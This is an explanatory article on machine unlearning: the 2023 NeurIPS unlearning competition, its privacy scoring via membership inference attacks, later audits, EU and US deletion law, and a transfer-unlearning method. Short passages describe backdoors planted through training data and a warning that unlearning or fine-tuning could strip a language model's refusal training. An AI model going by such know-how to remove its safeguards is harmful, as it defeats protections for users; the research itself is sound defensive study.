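# Vincent Dumoulin's work on machine unlearning and what it means for privacy and AI safety

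## What is machine unlearning, and why do Vincent Dumoulin's papers say it is needed?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine learning model so that a chosen part of its training data no longer influences it. The term dates from a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, and interest in it has grown since data protection laws gave people a right to demand that their personal data be erased. In 2023, researchers from Google and several universities and institutes ran the first competition on unlearning at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. Vincent Dumoulin, a researcher at Google DeepMind, helped organise it and co-wrote two papers on unlearning in 2024.

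### Why deleting the photographs is not enough

The competition's example was a model that estimates a person's age group from a photograph of their face. After the model is trained, some of the people in the training photographs ask the operator to delete their data. The operator can remove the image files from its database in minutes, but the model will still give the same answers.

This follows from how such a model learns. Training software runs each photograph through a neural network, compares the output with the correct age group and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to shrink the error. After training, the model runs on those weights alone and no longer needs the photographs. The operator can't simply subtract one photograph's contribution, because each adjustment depends on the weights produced by the earlier ones, so a single photograph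 affects every adjustment that follows. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the report on the competition, describes tracing that influence accurately and efficiently as an open problem.

Many training examples, such as one face among tens of thousands, probably have too little effect on a model to matter, but some have a strong effect. In the talk *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?*, Triantafillou (2024) cites a definition under which a learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the model predicts that label correctly only when the example was in the training set. An unusual face could easily meet this definition. Triantafillou also points to language models that reproduce training text word for word and image generators that reproduce individual training pictures.

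Outsiders can exploit such traces through a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. In one simple version, the attacker collects the model's outputs for images that were in the training set and images that were not, then trains a second, small model to separate the two groups. The attacker then gives this second model the output for a particular person's photograph. If it classifies the photograph as a training image, the attacker has learned that the person's picture was part of the collection, even though the file has been deleted. If the collection consisted of one clinic's patients, for example, that fact alone would be sensitive. Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023), in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, base much of their case for unlearning on this possibility.

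### Retraining and its cheaper substitutes

The photographs whose influence the operator wants to remove form the forget set. The rest of the training data, which the model may keep using, is the retain set. In the competition, each person's pictures all went into the same set, and the forget set was roughly 2% of the training data.

One way to fully meet a deletion request is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set. Because the forget set had no influence on the retrained model's weights, the field uses this model as the standard for judging unlearning algorithms. In the notation of Triantafillou and colleagues, a training algorithm *A* applied to the full dataset *D* gives the original model *A(D)*, and leaving out the forget set *S* gives the retrained model *A(D \ S)*. An unlearning algorithm *U* starts from the original model and produces *U(A(D), S, D)*.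 The closer this result is to the retrained model, the better *U* has worked.

Retraining doesn't produce a single fixed model. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end with slightly different weights. Measuring how close unlearning comes to retraining therefore means comparing the distribution of models that unlearning produces over many runs with the distribution that retraining produces. In exact unlearning, the two distributions are the same. For deep neural networks, the only known way to achieve this is to retrain all or part of the model.

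Retraining is too expensive for large models. The organisers could retrain their small age predictor hundreds of times to score the entries, but a developer who has spent heavily on one training run of a large model cannot repeat it for every deletion request, and the requests may keep arriving. Partial retraining helps somewhat. A developer can split the data among several sub-models, combine their outputs, and retrain only the sub-models that saw the deleted examples. However, if the requests affect every sub-model, all of them must be retrained, and the combined model may also be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

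Most research has gone into approximate unlearning instead, which changes the existing model with less computation and aims to come close to the retrained model, usually without proof that it does. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further, on the retain set only. This relies on the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when they are trained on other material. More direct methods run the training procedure in reverse on the forget set, so that the error on those examples grows, or fine-tune the model on the forget set with random labels. Every such method has to balance forgetting against running time and utility, which is how well the model still does its intended task. For example, adding random noise to the weights removes information about the forget set but also damages everything else the model has learned.

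The missing proof is also a practical problem. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) reports a test of whether an unlearned model is closer to a retrained model or to the original. Of the approximate methods tested, only random labelling passed, while fine-tuning and two others failed. The implementations were simplified, so the result is a poor guide to which method is best, but it does show that an unchecked method may not work.

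A developer could also try to prevent the problem. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single training example can affect a model, so in principle it would make later removal unnecessary. In *Machine Unlearning*, a set of slides from the organising team, Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues object that the standard way of training with this guarantee reduces accuracy. They hope unlearning can offer a better trade-off, because it has to deal only with the examples that someone asks to remove.

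### Dumoulin's part in the work

Dumoulin is one of 14 named organisers of the competition and the seventh of 15 authors of its report. He is also the second of four authors of the other 2024 paper, *Data Selection for Transfer Unlearning* (Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2024), which concerns data whose owner withdraws permission to train on it.

Most of his research is on other subjects. ML Anthology's *Dumoulin, Vincent* lists 15 publications, on topics including image generation, artistic style transfer, few-shot learning (in which a model learns a new category from a handful of examples) and modelling human preferences to train language models. He also works on animal sounds, and co-authored *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks* (Burns, Harrell and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model trained on birds and other mostly land-based species could help identify whales.

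There is no known statement on unlearning by Dumoulin alone. ML Anthology's list of his papers includes none on the subject. His alumni page at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, lists the two joint papers, and his Google Research page has nothing on unlearning. The programme for the competition's NeurIPS session lists talks by several other organisers but none by him.

This limits which views anyone can attribute to Dumoulin. Each author of a joint paper accepts responsibility for it, but readers cannot tell who proposed a given argument, or whether all 15 authors consider it equally important. The positions in the two papers are therefore their authors' joint positions. Dumoulin is less closely connected to the 2023 announcement, which Pedregosa and Triantafillou wrote on behalf of the organisers and which lists him in the acknowledgements. No source supports the claim that Dumoulin believes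 unlearning will make AI safer.

### The reasons the texts give

Four texts from the competition explain why unlearning matters, some more broadly than others: the announcement, the introduction to the 2024 report, the organisers' website, *Machine Unlearning Competition*, and the conference abstract by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues (2023), *NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Competition*.

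| Text | Deletion rights | Privacy | Inaccurate or outdated data | Harmful or manipulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement by Pedregosa and Triantafillou | Yes, without naming a law | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Website, *Machine Unlearning Competition* | Yes, citing European and Canadian law | Yes | No | No |
| Conference abstract by Triantafillou and colleagues | Yes, as the "right to be forgotten" | Yes | No | No |
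| Introduction to the 2024 report by Triantafillou and colleagues | Yes, as "deletion requests" | Yes | Yes | Harmful data only |

Deletion rights and privacy appear in all four, usually together, but they are separate reasons for unlearning. A right to deletion gives people control over their data, so someone may ask for a photograph to be withdrawn even if anyone can find it online and the model would never reveal anything about it. The privacy concern is that a model may leak its training data, and the website and the abstract both start from the observation that large models tend to memorise details of that data. The face-photograph case involves both reasons, which makes it a convenient test. It is also the only case the competition tested, so only argument supports the wider motives.

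Removing inaccurate or outdated data serves the model's users, who want correct answers. The announcement gives labelling errors and changes in the environment as examples. These cases need not involve anyone's rights, and the retrained model may no longer be the right standard. If annotators labelled 500 teenagers as adults and the developer found only 100 of the mistakes, a model retrained without those 100 would still learn from the other 400. The appendix to the 2024 report mentions work on this problem, called "corrective unlearning", where success means undoing the bad behaviour that the faulty data caused. When training data mixes up two categories, one measure of success is how much the model still confuses them after unlearning.

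Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues likewise argue that unlearning has uses beyond privacy. In their survey of the literature, they add removing biases and reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. It is doubtful that one technique could serve all these purposes. In the 2024 talk, Triantafillou asked whether the same approaches could really solve all these problems and whether the same metrics could measure success.

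### What "safety" refers to

The 2024 report is the only one of the four texts to give safety as a reason for unlearning. Its introduction attributes "legal, privacy, safety violations and inaccurate predictions" to "harmful, incorrect or outdated training data". The safety concern here is harm that a model does because it learned from bad examples, such as a chatbot that picked up abusive language from abusive posts. The report's own example of a beneficial use of unlearning is removing toxic examples. Triantafillou's talk is more specific, listing bias, toxicity, harmful outputs and backdoors under the motive "Improve safety (?)". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data and that is triggered by a particular input.

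Neither the four texts nor *Data Selection for Transfer Unlearning* names hazardous knowledge as a target, meaning knowledge in a model that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The term "harmful data" doesn't fit this knowledge well, because the introduction to the 2024 report is about defects in the data. A sound virology paper isn't incorrect, outdated or toxic, but a reader could use its accurate information to cause harm.

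Other statements about safety from the same group of researchers need similar caution. The organising team concludes in its slides that unlearning is "essential to safely deploy AI systems at scale", but the dangers it describes are memorised personal details and people's loss of control over their data. In a post that Dumoulin did not co-write, Ribero now lists "AI safety" alongside regulatory compliance and model quality as a reason for unlearning, without explaining which harms the term covers.

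### How unlearning could itself do harm

An appendix to the 2024 report on the effects of unlearning on society warns that someone could use an unlearning algorithm to remove "good" examples and end up with a model more toxic or biased than the original. This is possible because the algorithm accepts whatever forget set its user supplies, and nothing in the definition of unlearning requires the contents to be bad.

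The second warning is that unlearning could remove a large language model's safeguards. Developers often teach a model to refuse abusive or dangerous requests by training it on examples of the behaviour they want. Triantafillou and colleagues write that if a model learned its toxicity filters this way, someone could "in theory" make it unlearn those examples and create an unsafe model.

The authors raise this possibility but did not test it; their experiments used image classifiers, which have no such defences. They also do not discuss who could do it. Their formal definition gives the unlearning algorithm the model's weights, the forget set and the full training data, and few people outside the developer would have all three. But simpler methods need less. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it, and an attacker who wants to weaken its refusals does not need to match a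 retrained model exactly.

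## What privacy guarantee did the 2023 unlearning competition test, and how well did the entries do?

The competition's organisers scored each entry by how hard it was to tell its unlearned models from models retrained without the forget set. They adapted this criterion from differential privacy, which offers a mathematical guarantee. But they tested it by experiment, so the scores were only estimates and didn't guarantee privacy, even for the winning entries. Several entries scored higher than the published methods of the time.

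### The definition

For a fixed dataset *D*, forget set *S* and training algorithm *A*, Triantafillou and colleagues call an unlearning algorithm *U* (ε, δ)-unlearning if two inequalities hold for every set *R* of possible models:

Pr[*A(D \ S)* ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*U(A(D), S, D)* ∈ *R*] + δ

Pr[*U(A(D), S, D)* ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A(D \ S)* ∈ *R*] + δ

No outcome may be much more likely under retraining than under unlearning, or vice versa. The factor e^ε caps the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε and δ are both 0, the two distributions are identical and unlearning is exact. An ε of 0.5 allows a ratio of about 1.6, while an ε of 6 allows a ratio of about 400, which is a very weak guarantee.

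Differential privacy uses almost the same inequality, but requires it to hold between the results of training on any two datasets that differ in a single example. *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), the organisers' scoring document, explains that if a training algorithm is differentially private for groups of up to *k* examples, a developer asked to delete *k* or fewer examples can leave the model unchanged and still satisfy the definition of unlearning.

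Earlier theoretical work on unlearning required the inequalities to hold for worst-case datasets and forget sets, but the organisers dropped that requirement. Even a proof that an algorithm met their definition would therefore cover only one dataset and one deletion request.

### From an attacker's mistakes to a score

Nobody knows how to calculate ε for most approximate methods on deep networks, so the organisers estimated it by playing a guessing game. An attacker receives a model and has to say whether it is unlearned or retrained. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that the attacker takes for retrained ones, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that the attacker takes for unlearned ones. If ε and δ are small, no attacker can keep both rates low. Low error rates are therefore evidence of a large ε, which the organisers estimate,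 using natural logarithms, as

ε = max { log[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }

Suppose δ is 0, the FPR is 0.2 and the FNR is 0.3. The attacker then answers "retrained" for 70% of the retrained models and 20% of the unlearned ones, a ratio of 3.5. The definition allows a ratio of at most e^ε, so ε must be at least log 3.5, or about 1.25. The attacker answers "unlearned" for 80% of the unlearned models and 30% of the retrained ones, which requires an ε of only about 0.98, so the estimate is the larger value, 1.25.

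The organisers played this game separately for each photograph in the forget set. They ran the photograph through 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models and recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group. An attack is a rule for guessing from this confidence whether a model was unlearned or retrained. Some attacks use a single cut-off, while others use two and assign everything between them to whichever set of models has the more tightly bunched values, because some unlearning methods produce a narrow cluster in the middle of the retrained models' range.

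For each photograph, the organisers tried many cut-offs and kept the largest ε, which comes from the strongest attack. A weak attack can fail even against a poor algorithm. If an attacker guessed at random, for example, the two error rates would both be 0.5 and the formula would give an ε of 0, so every algorithm would look perfect.

The organisers then converted each ε into points. A photograph with an ε below 0.5 earns 1 point, and the points halve with every further step of 0.5, so the ε of 1.25 in the example earns 0.25 points. (The formula printed in the 2024 report would give 0.5, because it counts the steps from 0. The report's text numbers them from 1, as does the scoring document, which lists 0.25 for this range.)

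Forgetting quality is the average number of points per example in the forget set. To get the final score, the organisers multiplied it by two measures of utility. The first is the unlearned models' accuracy on the retain set divided by the retrained models' accuracy on it, and the second is the same ratio for new test images. An entry with a forgetting quality of 0.4 and 95% of the retrained models' accuracy on both sets would score about 0.36.

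### The competition and its entries

The organisers trained a ResNet-18, a small standard network for classifying images, to sort faces from the CASIA-SURF dataset into ten age groups, and it classified 96% of the test images correctly. Between September and November 2023, 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. The teams submitted code without seeing the photographs, the trained models or the attacks. The organisers rejected any algorithm that took longer than roughly 20% of the time needed for retraining. For the final ranking, they divided the photographs into a new forget set and retain set, so that nobody could win by fitting an algorithm to one split.

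Most of the leading entries first erased information from the model and then repaired the damage. The winner, Fanchuan, first pushed the model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities for all ten age groups. It then alternated between two steps for eight rounds. One step contrasted the model's outputs for forgotten photographs with its outputs for retained ones, and the other was ordinary training on the retain set to restore accuracy.

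Sebastian, which came fourth, used a cruder method that reset the 99% of weights closest to zero in the network's main layers, then trained the model on the retain set while keeping its overall certainty close to the original model's. Because so little of the original model remains, this is close to retraining with a small head start. In the organisers' later analysis, Sebastian had the best forgetting quality but also lost the most points for reduced utility.

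### How well the entries did

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues re-ran seven of the top eight entries with more models and compared them with five published methods. They left out the fifth-placed entry because they could not reproduce it. Several entries beat the published methods on both forgetting quality and final score. The comparison favoured the entries because entrants had spent weeks improving them against that final score. To compensate, Triantafillou and colleagues used the same score to choose the published methods' settings, though they concede that this is often too demanding to do in practice.

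The analysis also covered the field's most common measure, the "accuracy gap", which is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. A small gap is supposed to mean good unlearning. Retrained models classified 85.6% of the photographs in the forget set correctly, compared with 93.6% for models that were only trained further on the retain set. This 8-point gap correctly indicated poor forgetting. But several methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting quality, probably because accuracy measures only whether an answer is right, while an attacker can also use the model's confidence in it.

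The results carried over only partly to other data. Triantafillou and colleagues tried the methods on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters, where the task was to forget certain writers. They kept the settings from the face data or adjusted them slightly. Sebastian was by far the best method with unchanged settings. For Fanchuan, they found no settings that worked well within the small range they searched. Random labelling, an older and simpler method, beat some of the top entries. They note that more tuning might change this order, but a developer who has to tune a method extensively for each new dataset loses some of the computation that unlearning was meant to save.

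*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) ran a broader test, comparing 18 methods, including the competition's top seven, on five image datasets and two kinds of network, with 300 combinations of settings per method. The second- and fifth-placed entries were among the most consistent and also resisted a strong membership inference attack. The fifth-placed entry, which the organisers could not reproduce, transposes the weights in some layers and then trains on the retain set. The competition's best-performing method was less reliable across datasets and networks.

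Cadet and colleagues also found that plain fine-tuning on the retain set was a dependable baseline if they chose its settings well, although it had the lowest forgetting quality in the organisers' analysis. The two groups used different measures and forget sets, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a method's rank depends heavily on the test. The competition shows that better methods exist for one task, though developers would need to test any of them again before using them elsewhere.

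### Why a good score is not a guarantee

A successful attack gives only a lower bound on ε, because somebody may later find a better one. The organisers' attacks also looked at a single number per photograph and model, so they could have missed other traces in the weights. The estimates can also be too high, because the organisers chose the cut-offs and calculated the error rates on the same models, which makes the attacks look stronger than they are. When they calculated the error rates on fresh models instead, forgetting quality rose somewhat and the ranking stayed the same.

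The scoring document offers "no guarantees" that the metric is flawless or that the results will apply in other settings. A more recent paper, *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, 2026), is also limited in its aims. It presents a tool for "empirically falsifying unlearning claims", which can't prove that a claim is true.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) shows how much the choice of attack matters. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, made each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images, and then tried to tell the unlearned images from images the model had never seen. A commonly used weak attack applies one rule to all images, while the stronger attack builds a separate rule for each image, using 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

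Before any unlearning, both attacks were right about 78% of the time. After the two most successful unlearning methods, the weak attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The strong attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times the weak attack's. Anyone relying on the weak attack would have greatly overestimated the privacy these methods provide. The weak attack ranked the methods in a similar order, though, so it may still help a developer choose between them. Hayes and colleagues saw a similar difference between the two attacks when they tested a language model.

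The competition avoided this mistake because its attacks also use a separate rule for each photograph. But Hayes and colleagues also found that unlearning can expose people who never asked for deletion. After unlearning with one method, the attack worked better than before on nearly 70% of the retained images they examined. They suspect that further training on the retain set makes the model fit those images too closely. Most of the leading competition entries use this kind of training to repair the model, and the competition's final score would not detect the problem because it tests the retain set only for accuracy.

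### The average and the worst-off person

Forgetting quality is an average over the photographs in a forget set, but a person who asks for deletion wants their own photograph forgotten. Suppose half of the photographs have an ε below 0.5 and the other half an ε above 6. Each photograph in the first half earns 1 point and each in the second almost nothing, so forgetting quality is about 0.5. An algorithm that gives every photograph an ε of 0.7 gets the same score, although it leaves nobody nearly as exposed as the people in the second half.

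This matters in practice because some photographs in the competition's data had an ε near the measurable maximum of about 6 under every method the organisers analysed. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that every method they tested left some of the forgotten images more exposed than before. The 2025 paper *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* also criticises average-case testing and reports privacy risks that earlier evaluations underestimated.

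The organisers considered scoring each algorithm on the photograph where it did worst. They decided against it because many algorithms do about equally badly on their worst case, so the scores would have been hard to tell apart. That is reasonable for a contest, but it means we can learn little from the winning score about how well any one person is protected. To promise privacy, a developer would need to report the worst values alongside the average.

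### The cost of checking

Estimating ε requires retraining many models, which unlearning is meant to avoid. Triantafillou and colleagues compared several versions of their evaluation. Each version produced 20 estimates of forgetting quality, and each estimate used 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models.

| Version of the evaluation | Original models to train | Models to retrain |
|---|---|---|
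| New models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Repeated draws from a shared pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| One set of models, reused throughout | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| One original model and one set of retrained models | 1 | 1,024 |

The competition used the version that needed the least computation, with 512 retrained models and a single estimate. This version underestimated Fanchuan's forgetting quality, while the others gave similar results and ranked the algorithms in the same order. That is useful for researchers comparing methods, but it doesn't help a developer who lacks the resources to retrain a large model even once.

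Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that if checking a method takes much more computation than retraining, it "defeats the purpose" of approximate unlearning. One possible answer is to evaluate a method thoroughly once and then reuse it for later requests, but they note that this would require strong evidence that the method performs equally well on new forget sets and datasets. The FEMNIST results give reason to doubt that it would, as does a 2024 study by Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, which found that the characteristics of the forget set substantially affect the difficulty of unlearning. The competition's own forget sets were narrow, as almost all the photographs came from the most common age group.

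Google researchers have since tried to reduce the number of samples that audits need. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) developed statistical tests for whether two sets of model outputs come from different distributions. Their test caught violations of differential privacy with far fewer samples than an older tool, but they did not show a comparable reduction for unlearning. Some privacy violations also remained hard to catch. With 5,000 samples, the test detected the hardest of six faulty privacy mechanisms only 9% of the time, against 0% for the older tool.

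Their unlearning experiment instead casts doubt on the standard itself. They trained a network on a set of small images, had it unlearn ten of them, and compared the result with a retrained model. They also retrained some models from scratch without the ten images, using half as many training steps. The test flagged these models every time, even when it allowed for an ε of 0.1, but at that allowance it never flagged the models unlearned by random labelling. A model can therefore differ measurably from the chosen retrained model without retaining anything about the deleted data, so a poor ε doesn't always mean a privacy leak.

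This problem led Ribero and colleagues to propose the looser, relative test described earlier, which correctly cleared all the models retrained from scratch. But a model can pass by being only slightly closer to the retrained model than to the original, so passing doesn't show that an attacker would fail to identify a particular person's photograph. The auditor also needs a retrained model to compare against.

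## What has to be removed when someone withdraws permission to use their data?

European law can require a developer to erase the data it holds and sometimes also to deal with what a trained model has retained from it. Regulators and legal scholars disagree about how much the developer must do about the model. The other 2024 paper that Dumoulin co-wrote, *Data Selection for Transfer Unlearning*, describes a way to avoid part of this problem, in which the developer never trains on data that its owner might withdraw and uses it only to choose other training data.

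### What the right to erasure covers

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data, but only on certain grounds. The grounds listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* include that the organisation no longer needs the data or that it processed the data unlawfully. Withdrawn consent is also a ground, provided the organisation has no other lawful basis for using the data.

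That condition matters because many developers never relied on consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, notes in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that private companies often rely on "legitimate interest" instead. This lets a company use people's data without their permission, provided it needs the data for a lawful purpose that their interests do not outweigh. An appeal court in Cologne backed Meta's training on its users' public data, the law firm Freshfields (2025) reports. People whose data is used on this basis have no consent to withdraw. They can object, but the company may refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue.

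The privacy group noyb (2026), in *AI*, criticises a GDPR amendment that would presume companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. EU governments approved the amendment in October 2026, but it is not yet law. It refers to the existing right to object.

### Whether the right reaches a model's weights

The GDPR applies to a model only if the model contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concludes that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. National regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain it through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB mentions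 membership inference as one way to get information out of a model, so the attacks researchers use to score unlearning could also provide legal evidence.

If a developer can show that its model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, even if the original training was unlawful. Otherwise, regulators can order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed data. Where that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. The EDPB lists unlearning among the voluntary measures a developer might take.

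The French regulator, CNIL, accepts this framework and adds practical advice in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). It holds that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, so people can exercise their rights over the model as well as the dataset. It regards retraining as the most effective remedy. If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can filter the model's outputs instead, but this leaves the data in the weights.

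Two of CNIL's examples show how it would weigh a request. In the first, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a language model that gives users accurate information about public roles. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In the second, a model trained on insurance cases reveals the financial settlement of one person's claim, and the developer must in principle propose a solution. CNIL also warns that as unlearning techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

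Some legal scholars disagree with CNIL about cost. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) quote a 2023 paper in which Juliussen and colleagues argue that people can demand full retraining under Article 17 because no other method has a proven guarantee. There is also no standard way to verify approximate unlearning, and no reliable way to find everything a model has memorised about one person. Erasing data from a model doesn't change the copies or adapted versions that other companies have made. Grasshoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to notify everyone who has downloaded a public model such as Meta's Llama, which has over a billion downloads.

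Little enforcement exists to settle these disputes. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as the only such fine over generative AI.

An owner whose data isn't personal, such as a music publisher, can't use Article 17 and has to rely on copyright or a contract. A Munich court ruled in 2026 that a music model contains copies of the songs it has memorised, because users can get them back out. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), this contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, concludes that training a language model involves copying protected works,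 but he treats the questions about training in the case he is advising on as hypothetical.

### The American alternative: delete the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took a blunter approach in its case against Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition by default for most users and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under the settlement the FTC (2021) announced, the company had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' images. The final order, quoted in Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, covers models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

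The purpose was to stop the company from profiting from deception. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* compares keeping such a model to keeping the gains of misconduct. The JOLT Digest notes that earlier settlements with Google and Facebook had imposed large fines but let the companies keep their algorithms.

Under the GDPR, a developer may be able to keep a model by showing that no personal data remains in it. That would make no difference under the Everalbum order, which depends on how the company built the model, so approximate unlearning would not have saved the model. However, the order was a remedy for one company's conduct and doesn't give individuals a general right to have models deleted.

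### An owner who forbids only training

When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no settled legal standard for complying with a deletion request in machine learning. They argue that the definition of unlearning should depend on its purpose, and that definitions designed for privacy can be too strict for other purposes.

The paper's example is a hypothetical data owner who no longer wants a developer to train on their data but still wants the model to work well for them. This owner might forbid training but allow indirect uses, such as checking the model's performance. For instance, a breeder of a rare dog might withdraw photographs from training but still want a pet recognition app to identify the breed. The strict (ε, δ) definition would require the developer to remove every influence of the photographs, which is more than the breeder asked for.

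The method that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues propose is for transfer learning, in which a developer takes a model trained for one task and fine-tunes it for another. It requires a permanent dataset, meaning one that nobody will ask to withdraw. The developer then takes these steps:

1. Use the pretrained model to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its features.
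2. For each category in the withdrawable data, such as a dog breed, calculate how similar every permanent image is to each withdrawable image, using the dot product of their embeddings. Average the results for each permanent image.
3. Select a fixed number of permanent images with the highest averages and relabel them as that category, whatever their original labels were.
4. Give the model a new output layer and fine-tune the whole network on the selected images, plus any images for the new task that are permanent.

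The developer never fine-tunes on the breeder's photographs. If the breeder withdraws them, the developer can delete the files and leave the model unchanged.

### Why the method counts as exact unlearning

Training data can affect both a model's weights and the developer's choices, such as the training settings or which other data to include. The strict definition requires the developer to remove both kinds of influence. Dziugaite, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a looser definition with two other colleagues in 2024, called relative unlearning, which lets the developer keep those choices.

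Let θ*(D)* be the choices that the developer makes using the full dataset *D*, and let *S* be the forget set, as before. The two definitions compare the unlearned model with different retrained models:

- Strict unlearning: *A(D \ S*; θ*(D \ S))*
- Relative unlearning: *A(D \ S*; θ*(D))*

The developer repeats both the choices and the training without the forget set in the first case, but only the training in the second.

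For data selection, θ*(D)* is the set of permanent images that the developer picked. Once that set is fixed, the breeder's photographs aren't used in training, so retraining without them produces the same distribution of models. The method is therefore exact under the relative definition, even though the developer does nothing when a request arrives. It isn't exact under the strict definition, because a selection made without the photographs might contain different images.

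Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues acknowledge that the strictness of relative unlearning depends on what counts as a choice. In the extreme case, a developer could count the finished weights as a choice, and a model trained on all the withdrawn data would then pass unchanged. A claim of "exact" unlearning is therefore useful to a data owner only if they have agreed to the specific indirect use that the definition ignores.

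### How well the substitute images work

The experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to pretrain the model and as the permanent dataset. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report results for eight target datasets, with 1,000 training images from each. They left a ninth dataset, of retinal scans, out of the main results because about 70% of its images belonged to one category.

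In the most demanding test, every target image could be withdrawn, so the developer could fine-tune only on substitutes from ImageNet. The upper bound was the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on all the target images without unlearning. The method came close to this bound on Pets, which contains cat and dog breeds, and on Caltech101, which contains many kinds of object. A clear gap remained on Flowers102 and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The selected ImageNet images gave no benefit on SVHN, which contains house numbers, or on Resisc45, which also contains overhead images.

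On most datasets, the selected images worked much better than random ImageNet images with the same new labels, so the selection itself helped. In a second set of tests, 5% to 90% of the target images were permanent. On the datasets where selection worked, it helped most when few images were permanent, and on Pets the breeds with few or no permanent images gained most.

The benefit was larger when the target images resembled ImageNet. Selecting more substitutes improved accuracy on Pets, but on SVHN it either didn't help or made the model worse. So the method works best when the withdrawn data is easy to replace. The developer would lose the most if an owner withdrew unusual images, and the method would probably help least in that case.

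The small training sets also favoured the method. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues chose them so that a model trained only on the permanent target images would do worse than one trained on all the data, because unlearning would otherwise be trivial. With more permanent data, a developer might not need substitutes.

They also compared data selection with two approximate unlearning methods. Data selection was clearly more accurate on Pets and no worse on SVHN. They used accuracy on the withdrawn images to decide when the approximate methods had forgotten enough, but the competition's organisers found this to be a poor measure of forgetting.

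### What the model could still reveal

The withdrawn images still influence the model through the selection. If the breeder supplied the only photograph of a breed, the average similarity depends on that photograph alone, and the selected images are its closest matches in ImageNet. Anyone who worked out which images the developer had selected could get a rough idea of what the photograph showed.

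The more photographs a category has, the less their average reveals about each one. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compare this to adding noise, and note that several withdrawn images may lead to the same substitute. But averaging involves no randomness, so it doesn't provide differential privacy by itself. The researchers leave the method's privacy properties to future work.

They also point out that even exact unlearning can expose deleted data. An attacker with access to the model before and after a deletion can give both versions the same photograph. If the second version is noticeably less confident about it, the photograph was probably among the deleted ones. Retraining from scratch doesn't prevent this, because the attacker learns from the difference between the versions. Chen and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2021, and Grasshoff and colleagues cite a 2024 study that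 reconstructed deleted data.

Data selection avoids this attack because the model doesn't change after a request. That is an advantage over retraining, but it doesn't show how much a single version of the model reveals. The protection would end if the developer later repeated the selection without the withdrawn images, for example when upgrading the model. Developers who retrain can reduce the risk by handling several requests in one round, which should make it harder to link a change in the model to one person. CNIL allows this within a deadline of one month, which developers can extend by two months.

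### Which requests the method could satisfy

| Request | Would data selection satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Stop training on the data, but continue indirect uses | Yes, with no change to the model |
| Stop all uses of the data | No. The developer would have to repeat the selection and fine-tuning without it |
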